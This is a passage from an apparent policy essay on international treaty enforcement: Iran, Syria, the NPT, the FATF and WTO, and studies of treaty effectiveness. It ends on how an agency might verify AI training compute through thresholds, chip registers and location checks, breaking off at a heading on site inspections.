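In August 2002 an exile group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites in Iran, and inspectors later found that the country had hidden enrichment work for about 18 years. Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, and it applied the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, until February 2006. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council the following February. Over the next four years the Council passed six resolutions telling Iran to stop enriching, four of which imposed sanctions. Iran kept building centrifuges and had about 19,000 by 2013. American and European sanctions on its oil and banks hurt it far more than the Council's did, and cut its oil exports by about half from 2012.

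In July 2015 Iran accepted a deal with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union. Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, give up most of its stock and remove two-thirds of its centrifuges in exchange for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months.

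The negotiators also found a way round the veto, which permanent members of the Council can normally use to block sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back. Russia, which had agreed to this procedure in advance, could not block their return.

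Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, but President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, which also threatened foreign companies. European governments stayed in, but big European companies left Iran to keep access to the American market. The main limits were due to expire by about 2030, as the deal's critics had objected, but Iran began exceeding them in 2019. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which no other NPT member without nuclear weapons has done.

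### Bombing, and what inspectors lost

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In September the director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister signed procedures in Cairo for resuming inspections, but Iran declared them void on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution against it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

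Meanwhile, Britain, France and Germany had used the 2015 procedure to bring the six old resolutions back into force in September 2025. Russia and China refuse to recognise them. Iran goes further and says the Council no longer has any standing on the matter because the resolution endorsing the deal expired on 18 October 2025, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026). The reversed veto formally restored the sanctions, but China buys most of Iran's oil, and sanctions do limited damage when the main customer ignores them.

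The Board still had to refer its June 2025 finding to the Security Council, but it put this off three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The four Western sponsors attributed the delay to patience with Iran in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and Russia and China could veto any action the Council tried to take. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). A day later China and Russia again rejected the legitimacy of the UN committee that oversees the sanctions, effectively blocking its work, according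 to Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026).

Before the bombing, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency believes that over 200 kilograms is at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but can't verify any of the stock. Satellite images have shown vehicles coming and going at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it. Inspectors also don't know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant, which they were due to visit on the day the bombing started.

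The only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the agency can't demand inspections while it refuses to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Grossi had told the Board on the first day of the attacks that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but Iran wanted him to blame the attackers.

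The bombing destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, after two decades of resolutions had failed to stop Iran's enrichment. It also ended the inspections that had let outsiders know, to the kilogram, how much enriched uranium Iran had. Other governments may conclude that declaring a plant to inspectors helps an enemy target it. Iran has not left the NPT, and it says it will resume its obligations when conditions allow.

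### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States prepared air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that autumn. In Resolution 2118, the Security Council decided to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it order sanctions or force, if Syria broke its commitments.

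Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country by ship in June 2014. Nobody had removed a chemical arsenal during a civil war before. But the declaration was incomplete, and government helicopters had already started dropping chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that a country may own but may not use as a weapon. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint team from the UN and the OPCW found the government responsible. That February, Russia had vetoed sanctions over earlier attacks, and in the autumn it vetoed renewing the team's mandate. The Security Council never imposed the measures it had promised.

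OPCW members partly got around the veto in June 2018, when they voted by 82 to 24 to let the agency itself name those responsible for attacks in Syria. Its investigators have since blamed the Syrian air force for several. In 2021 members suspended Syria's vote, which did President Bashar al-Assad almost no harm. American missiles hit a Syrian airbase in April 2017, and American, British and French missiles hit three more sites a year later. Investigators have not confirmed a deadly chemical attack since then. The strikes may be part of the reason, but by then the government was also winning the war and had less use for gas. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government invited the inspectors back to look for what he had hidden. The OPCW suspects there are more than 100 sites to check.

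### The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT's members meet every five years or so to review how it is working, and they could at least condemn a breach together. But they decide by consensus, so the country in breach can block a decision. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to fail. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes how the draft shrank from 13 pages to eight. A paragraph on North Korea disappeared, apparently because Russia objected. The United States insisted on keeping the line "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons" in the last text. Iran refused to accept it and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its facilities, as an earlier version had done. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, saw that there was no consensus and never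 put the text forward.

The five recognised nuclear powers, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments on their own disarmament. Nobody enforces the treaty's disarmament obligations either. All nine countries with nuclear weapons continued to modernise them in 2025, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026). At the end of the review conference, the United States proposed adopting the changes to the review process separately, but China and Russia objected. The failure to reach consensus has no direct legal effect, and every member's obligations continue, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The next review is in 2031.

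### Pressure through the banks

The Financial Action Task Force is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone, but governments rewrite their laws to stay off its lists. The G7 founded it in 1989 to combat the laundering of drug money, and it added terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001. Its 40 members are 38 countries and territories and two regional bodies, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. The other members suspended Russia in 2023. Nine regional groups apply its 40 recommendations to more than 200 countries and territories, most of which have no vote on the recommendations.

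To rate a country, officials from other governments study its laws and then spend about two weeks interviewing its regulators, police and bankers. They grade it on each recommendation and on 11 tests of whether the system works in practice, such as whether prosecutors win convictions. A country with poor grades normally gets a year to improve. If it doesn't, it may be put on the "grey list", which has recently had around twenty countries on it, and be given a plan of reforms with deadlines. The worst cases go on a "black list", currently North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

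Banks avoid listed countries because they fear large penalties. HSBC paid American authorities $1.9 billion in 2012, partly for handling Mexican drug money. When a country appears on a list, banks ask customers there for more documents, charge them more or close their accounts. Governments often hesitate to punish a cheat because doing so hurts them too, but a bank that avoids a listed country is protecting itself, and no government can veto its decision.

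Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cuts the capital flowing into a country by 7.6 per cent of its GDP on average. The effect is very large, and some of it may reflect the problems that got countries listed. Studies of earlier blacklists found little change in bank flows. There is firmer evidence that listing changes laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found that it significantly increased the number of countries that made financing terrorism a crime. While on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, Pakistan completed 34 required actions, and its courts jailed Hafiz Saeed, whom it had repeatedly detained and released. India and the United States blame him for the 2008 attacks in Mumbai.

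Poorer countries complain that rich countries write the rules and then escape them. For years the United States let people set up companies without recording who really owned them, a serious failing under the Task Force's own standard, but the Task Force has never listed it or any other G7 country. It has listed members such as Turkey and South Africa, so membership alone does not protect a country. Banks may also drop a whole country to avoid the work of telling good customers from bad, which cuts off charities and families who rely on money from relatives abroad. Some governments have used the rules on terrorist financing as an excuse to harass charities that criticize them. In 2024 the Task Force changed its criteria to put fewer of the poorest countries under review. It remains a popular model, and some writers want to copy it for AI.

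### Retaliation in trade

The World Trade Organization (WTO) leaves punishment to the injured country. A panel of three experts hears the complaint, and its ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it. If the loser doesn't comply within a reasonable time, the winner may raise tariffs on the loser's goods, and arbitrators cap the amount at the harm done.

This has worked even against the United States. In 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The European Union and others won a case against them, and the EU prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, many of them from states that mattered in the next election. Bush dropped the steel tariffs in December 2003, well ahead of schedule. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, also won a case against the United States, over internet gambling. In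 2007 arbitrators authorised it to retaliate by suspending American copyrights worth $21 million a year, because tariffs on American imports would mostly have hurt its own shoppers. Antigua has never done so, and the United States has never fully complied.

The WTO has had no working court of appeal since 11 December 2019. Its Appellate Body should have seven members, three of whom hear each case. Appointments need consensus, and the United States has blocked them since 2017, under presidents of both parties. It complains that the judges invented obligations that governments had never accepted, especially limits on tariffs against goods sold below cost. Governments that lose a case can still appeal, which stops the ruling from taking effect even though nobody can hear the appeal. The United States did this after panels ruled in December 2022 against its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium,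 and Indonesia did it over its ban on nickel exports. More than 50 WTO members, including the EU, China and Japan, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

### Who gives way

| Target | Pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Libya, to 2003 | UN and American sanctions, with an offer to lift them | Gave up its nuclear and chemical programmes |
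| North Korea, from 2006 | UN sanctions | Kept its weapons |
| Pakistan, 2018–22 | Grey list | Changed its laws and jailed militants |
| India, from 1998 | American and other sanctions over nuclear tests | Kept its weapons; most sanctions ended within about three years |
| United States, 2003 | Threat of European tariffs | Dropped its steel tariffs |
| Russia, from 2022 | Western sanctions and about $300 billion in frozen reserves | Kept fighting in Ukraine |

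Small states give way when they need foreign money or trade more than they need whatever they are being asked to give up. Libya wanted to sell oil, and its nuclear programme was years from producing a bomb. North Korea's leaders think the bomb keeps them alive, and they have cited Libya, where NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi eight years after he disarmed. The black list also adds little to the pressure on North Korea, because banks already avoid the country.

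Large states can often wait out punishment, because it also hurts the countries imposing it. India had never joined the NPT, so its nuclear tests did not violate it, but governments that disapproved of the tests soon wanted access to India's market and its help against China. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade with countries that refuse full inspection.

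A permanent seat on the Security Council gives a country added legal protection, which it can extend to its allies, as Russia did for Syria, but it doesn't protect the country from tariffs or action by banks. After Russia vetoed a Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to five, and governments that wanted to impose sanctions did so without the UN. Russia redirected its oil to India and China, which did not want to join the sanctions. The European threat over steel worked against an equally powerful country partly because the demand was small. Bush only had to drop a tariff and lose some votes in steel towns, whereas no government has yet found a penalty that would make a permanent member give up a war or a weapon it considers vital.

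## How much treaties change what states do

Unlike North Korea and Syria, most governments keep most of their treaty promises, usually without being threatened. In the early 1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists found this encouraging. They argued that governments break treaties mostly because the wording is vague, because they lack the staff or money to comply, or because circumstances have changed. If so, clearer rules, technical help and more openness would work better than sanctions. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund takes this approach.

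Chayes and Chayes, the group's best-known members, argued in *On compliance* (1993) that nobody can measure how well countries keep their agreements in general. They saw both the belief that nations usually comply and the cynical belief that nations cheat whenever it benefits them as starting assumptions.

### Easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argued that states' good record of complying with treaties showed much less than it seemed to. They imagined a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts to find out whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She finds no more than in a district that made no cuts, because orchestras that rehearse less choose easier pieces. Governments also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

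A count of broken promises therefore has to allow for a treaty's depth, or how much it requires of its members. Downs and colleagues show why depth matters with a model of two countries that agree to lower their tariffs from 100 per cent. Each country would gain by cheating while the other complied, and this gain grows faster than the treaty's benefit as the promised cut gets larger. A threat to suspend the deal for two rounds is enough to enforce a cut of 5 per cent, but even a threat to suspend it for ever cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

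Arms control during the Cold War fits this pattern. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze long-range land missiles at the number each side had or was already building, and the United States wasn't building any. SALT II, in 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, which was close to what both sides had planned. In trade, governments promised deeper cuts in barriers over time and also made it easier to punish violations. Before the World Trade Organization, an accused country could block a ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once in more than forty years.

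But some deep treaties have worked without penalties. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, and the START treaty of 1991 cut their long-range warheads by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues reply that these treaties may be shallower than they look, because the Soviet Union no longer existed and so no one could compare the cuts with what it would have done without a treaty. This reply is weak for the 1987 treaty, which came four years before the Soviet collapse. It also makes their argument hard to disprove, since anyone can explain away a successful deep treaty by saying the parties had wanted to disarm anyway.

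Their case is stronger on why governments break promises. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, but the Japanese cruiser Atago and the Italian cruiser Gorizia were both about a fifth heavier than their governments had announced. Vague wording or a shortage of staff would hardly explain that. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution in Europe and North America also fits poorly with the more forgiving view. Its wording is clear, the parties had enough time, and governments with more capacity complied no better. A lack of capacity probably does explain many minor breaches, such as the missing yearly reports under the Biological Weapons Convention.

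### Members and outsiders

Comparing countries that joined a treaty with countries that didn't can give a misleading measure of the treaty's effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 countries may join a treaty that bans some weapon. Twenty of them are interested in the weapon, and half of those will build it whether or not they join. The other 80 will never build it, so they give up nothing by joining, and nearly all of them join.

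| | Members | Members that build the weapon | Outsiders | Outsiders that build the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 76 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Interested | 4 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| All | 80 | 2 (2.5 per cent) | 20 | 8 (40 per cent) |

Outsiders are 16 times as likely as members to build the weapon, even though the treaty has done nothing. If the treaty instead stops all four interested members, the share of members that build it falls from 2.5 per cent to zero, while the share of outsiders stays at 40 per cent. The comparison looks nearly the same, although the treaty has now prevented two of the ten arsenals.

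The solution is to compare similar countries, for example only the interested ones. In the table this gives the right answer, because half of the interested countries build the weapon whether or not they join the treaty. In real cases, researchers have to guess which countries are interested, and governments have good reasons to hide their interest.

### Adding up 224 studies

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, pooled many such comparisons. They searched 11 databases, according to a summary Hoffman wrote for the advocacy group Democracy Without Borders, and screened 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that estimated the effect of a treaty between more than two countries. The main analysis used the 82 higher-quality studies, which gave 199 estimates for 53 treaties. They graded these studies with ROBINS-I,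 a standard checklist for assessing bias in non-randomized research, and judged only two to be at serious risk of bias.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with studies linking it to more child labour. The main postwar trade agreement was associated with less child labour, though that was not its purpose. In the policy brief *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

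Outside trade and finance, the researchers compared four features that negotiators can put into a treaty: enforcement, and procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. This is a bad sign for the Paris Agreement, which relies on reporting and review. Treaties also seemed to do better when fewer countries negotiated them, perhaps because the text gets weaker with each government that has to agree to it.

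The team published its plan in advance in *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, including the comparisons it would make by field, enforcement and number of countries. This makes it less likely that they searched the results for a pattern and then reported it as a finding, but other limits are harder to remove.

To combine studies of tariffs, torture and fish stocks, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, but it is a poor measure of the effect's size. If a treaty cuts pollution by 2 per cent and the standard error is 1 point, the statistic is 2. With four times as much data, the standard error halves and the statistic rises to 4, even though the treaty still cuts pollution by 2 per cent. Trade economists have far more data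 than most, because 150 countries make 11,175 trading pairs every year. This may partly explain why trade treaties did so well.

Studies may also find no effect because there is too little evidence. Poirier and Hoffman say that many of the treaties have "either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", which is milder than the title of their brief. The 53 treaties are a tiny share of the roughly 250,000 in existence, and they are the ones that researchers were able to study. Treaties that nearly every country joined at about the same time are the hardest to study, because few non-members remain for comparison. To estimate the effect of the ozone treaty, researchers had to model a world without it.

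The finding on enforcement has its own selection problem, because governments decide whether a treaty will have penalties. Those that already mean to comply risk little by accepting penalties, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. But if Downs and colleagues are right, negotiators add penalties mainly to difficult treaties, which would make enforcement look less effective than it is. Nobody knows which bias is larger. Selection could also explain why researchers found larger effects when they counted from signature instead of ratification or entry into force. Hoffman and colleagues think negotiating and signing change how governments behave, but some governments may sign only after they have begun to change.

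### The spread of nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them in 1963, and nine have them now. Many people credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the low number, but sceptics such as the political scientist Richard Betts argue that countries joined because they didn't want the bomb, which would mean the treaty didn't cause their restraint.

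Statistical studies are almost evenly split on whether members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) are less likely to seek or get nuclear weapons. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted 13 studies, of which six found that they were and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

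In 2016, Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to compare members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with similar non-members. They estimated how likely each country was to join in each year, based on its known characteristics, then matched a member in one year with a non-member that looked very similar. Non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, while members had a 1.14 per cent chance, about a sixth as high.

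Their estimate is probably the best available, and an unmeasured difference between members and non-members would have to be quite large to reverse it. But the difference most likely to matter is how much a government secretly wants the bomb, and no dataset records that. Few countries have tried to build a bomb, and historians are unsure when some of them started, so recoding two or three cases can change a result. CSIS doubts that statistics will ever settle the question.

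The NPT's members plainly included some countries interested in nuclear weapons, since Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Iran and Syria all joined and then hid nuclear work from inspectors. A treaty can also be useful if it only sorts countries by their intentions without changing what they do. When India, Pakistan and Israel refused to join the NPT, other governments learned which countries to watch.

The main rival explanation is pressure from the great powers, especially on their own allies. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted few states to have nuclear weapons. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have modelled the NPT as collusion in which each superpower restrained the countries that depended on it. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it feared that American troops would leave. The United States threatened South Korea's reactor finance and the alliance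 itself. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled a French reprocessing plant soon afterwards. Taiwan, which had ratified the treaty earlier, gave up similar work under American pressure.

Collusion between superpowers can't explain why the treaty outlasted the Soviet Union. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that China, France, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War. *A subtle call to greatness* gives a different great-power explanation. During the Cold War, a country could play the two superpowers off against each other, but after 1991 the United States could press the holdouts harder. In 1995 the United States got members to extend the treaty indefinitely, though many thought the terms unjust.

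The treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of American pressure because each made the other easier to use. American officials could ask South Korea to sign something that dozens of other countries had signed, a request that was easier to accept at home than a private order from an ally. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* sorts the explanations for joining into five groups: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits tied to the treaty and domestic politics. Several may be true of the same country, and comparing members with non-members can't show which ones are.

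### Organisations that keep meeting

An agency can also fail by doing very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, measured how active international economic organisations had been since 1950. About 52 per cent were functioning, about 10 per cent were essentially dead, and the remaining 38 per cent were what she calls zombies, which still exist but make little progress on the work they were set up to do. Outside economics, the UN's Military Staff Committee is somewhat similar. Governments created it to direct UN forces that they never provided, and it still meets every two weeks.

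Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay active if they could attract talented people and their staff could act with some independence. The link with talent may exist partly because able people tend to leave an organisation that has nothing to do.

Complete closure is more common than many scholars assumed. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, in *Death of international organizations*, calculates that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have ceased to exist. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, a policy brief for the United Nations University, says they very rarely die outright. Both could be right, because if each organisation had a 1 per cent chance of closing in any year, closures would seem rare, but about 40 per cent would be gone after 50 years.

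The brief suggests comparing an organisation's meetings and output with its own past record. If it still meets but produces less, it is stagnating. Governments then need to find out whether its members won't authorise action or its staff can't carry it out, because more money solves only the second problem. The WTO's missing appeal judges are a clear example of members not authorising action.

Stagnant organisations can recover. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation began in 1948 as a way to share out Marshall Plan aid. By the late 1950s the aid was over and talks on a European free trade area had failed, but ministers kept meeting. In 1961 they turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which now compares policies and collects statistics for rich countries. The IAEA also started slowly, until the NPT gave it a much bigger job. But people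 tend to remember the organisations that recovered, and Gray's figures suggest that many stagnant ones never do.

### Judging an agency in advance

These studies give a rough idea of how a new agency might do in a field that has none. Such an agency has a substantial chance of doing little, especially if it relies on reports alone. Its prospects are better if members get benefits that outsiders don't, as they do under a trade agreement.

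The studies can't be used to estimate the odds that a particular agency would succeed, because they average over treaties on subjects as different as whaling and bank regulation. Most of the data also come from governments that knew roughly what they were giving up, and none of the studies covers a technology changing as fast as AI is now. A finding that inspection has little effect on average would also be a poor guide to a field where inspectors could supply the only reliable evidence of cheating.

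Governments could make a new agency easier to judge by recording, before they sign, what each plans to do without it. Downs and colleagues had to estimate this afterwards, from the position on the day of signing or the trend in earlier years. This record would let outsiders tell a deep treaty from a shallow one. If an AI treaty only required companies to run safety tests that they already run, every member would comply and nothing would change. If one treaty required a 5 per cent cut in something harmful and every member delivered it, while another required 30 per cent and members managed only half, the second would have a worse compliance record but three times the effect.

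## What an agency for AI would inspect

No country can build a nuclear bomb without uranium or plutonium, and IAEA inspectors measure both by the kilogram. An agency for AI would also need something to measure. Most proposals would have it track compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, because compute comes from chips that inspectors could find and count.

### How developers train a frontier model

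A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, is a very long list of numbers called weights, which start out random. Training software feeds in a stretch of text, the model predicts the next piece of a word, and the software adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct piece more likely. It repeats this over trillions of word pieces. Developers then train the model further on tasks such as writing code, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

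Engineers measure this work in operations, which are single multiplications or additions. As a rule of thumb, each word piece takes six operations per weight, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion word pieces therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations (6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³).

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. At an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. They would draw roughly 32 megawatts, about as much as 25,000 American homes.

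### Why proposals count chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for inspecting compute. Outsiders can detect large computing sites by their power use, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and operations can be counted. None of this is true of the ideas behind a model, and most of it isn't true of the training data.

Chips also come from very few companies. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each nuclear item that supplier countries control has between six and 59 (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). The case for inspecting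 chips depends on AI systems continuing to improve with more computing power, and Belfield accepts that his plans would lose much of their appeal if that changed.

### The thresholds in law

Some laws already apply extra rules to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. An American executive order of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A law California passed later that year uses the same figure. Proposals for international agreements vary more. Among those that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the threshold for a ban ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

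Frontier training runs are now well above the limits in law. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It also estimates that the largest language-model runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ operations, according to New York Times figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

| Operations | Where the figure appears | H100 chips needed for 90 days | Approximate power |
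|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Strictest proposed ban | 320 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 3,200 | 3 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | California law; revoked American order | 32,000 | 32 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | Slightly more than GPT-6 Astra | 320,000 | 320 megawatts |

Newer chips are faster, so real training runs use fewer chips than the table suggests. The EU's threshold is about a hundredth of the compute used in the largest runs, so it covers many models that are no longer at the frontier. Ansari cites researchers who want to raise it to 10²⁶ operations.

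The EU and American rules both relied on developers to report their own compute, and neither the EU nor the US set up an independent way to check the numbers. When Epoch AI tried to list every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, several developers had published too little for a direct estimate, so Epoch had to infer the compute from how well the models performed.

### Where the comparison with uranium fails

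Inspectors would have to account for what each chip did and for how long, which is much harder than counting chips. A data centre that has just completed a forbidden training run still has every chip it started with. If someone takes plutonium from a plant, the plant has less of it, and the next material balance may show the gap.

A training run produces a file of weights. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from the American company Meta, has 400 billion of them. At one byte each they would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and Meta lets people download them. Copying the file leaves the original intact, so an inventory would not show that a copy had been taken. Weights also emit nothing that an instrument could measure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, because the two had identical first stages. Help Net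 Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) notes that a model's weights carry no comparable outward sign of how it will behave.

The IAEA's threshold for plutonium has stayed at 8 kilograms, but the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling as training methods improve. If the compute needed halves every year, the 32,000 chips in the example become 16,000 after one year and 4,000 after three. Yearly halving is a rounded assumption, and some published estimates are faster. To keep control of the same ability, an agency would have to lower its threshold repeatedly and watch more and smaller sites each time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that regulators lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given test score with fewer operations than before.

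Running a model may matter as much as training it. Producing one word piece takes about two operations per weight, or 2 × 10¹² for the trillion-weight model. At the same useful speed, the 32,000 chips that trained it could produce about 6.4 million word pieces, or roughly 50 books, a second. Even at a tenth of that speed, they could do the work of a very large number of people. A limit on training wouldn't restrict this use of the chips, or the further gains developers get from letting a finished model compute for longer on each question.

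An agency would think first of inspecting the best-funded frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs inside Google and Meta). Epoch AI estimates that together they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### Six kinds of evidence

The IAEA learned in Iraq that a country's declarations can be correct but incomplete. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, make the same distinction for AI. Inspectors would have to check that declared computing was what the developer said it was, and that nobody was doing large-scale undeclared computing. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each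 layer could verify compliance alone if governments fully developed it, so using several would allow for some to fail.

They conclude that states "could eventually" verify rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months, but engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of the tools this would require. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are slightly more hopeful about the near term. They find that most methods need years of research, but that physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology.

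### Chip registers

A register would list advanced AI chips by serial number, owner and location, starting at the factory. It would show who had enough chips for a large training run, but not what they were doing with them. No international register exists. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has records of shipments, but these don't show which chips are at a given site today.

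The register of chips would start out incomplete. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million, enough for about 30 simultaneous runs of the size in the example. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. The missing chips would therefore soon be a small share of the total, but they would be just as useful to whoever had them.

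An agency could test the register without sending inspectors to data centres. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy. Data centres already replace faulty chips, about nine a year for every 2,000 in one study, so removing a few more would cause little disruption. A chip could also show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a server at a known place. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

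Nvidia is developing location checks of this kind. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require them on exported American chips, passed a House of Representatives committee unanimously in March 2026. The method works only once a chip is installed and online, and a capable state might be able to interfere with it.

A chip register would reveal less than most other checks, though governments may still not want rivals to know how many chips they have and where. It would also often name a cloud company instead of the developer training the model, because some leading developers rent most of their computing power, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains.

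### Site inspections

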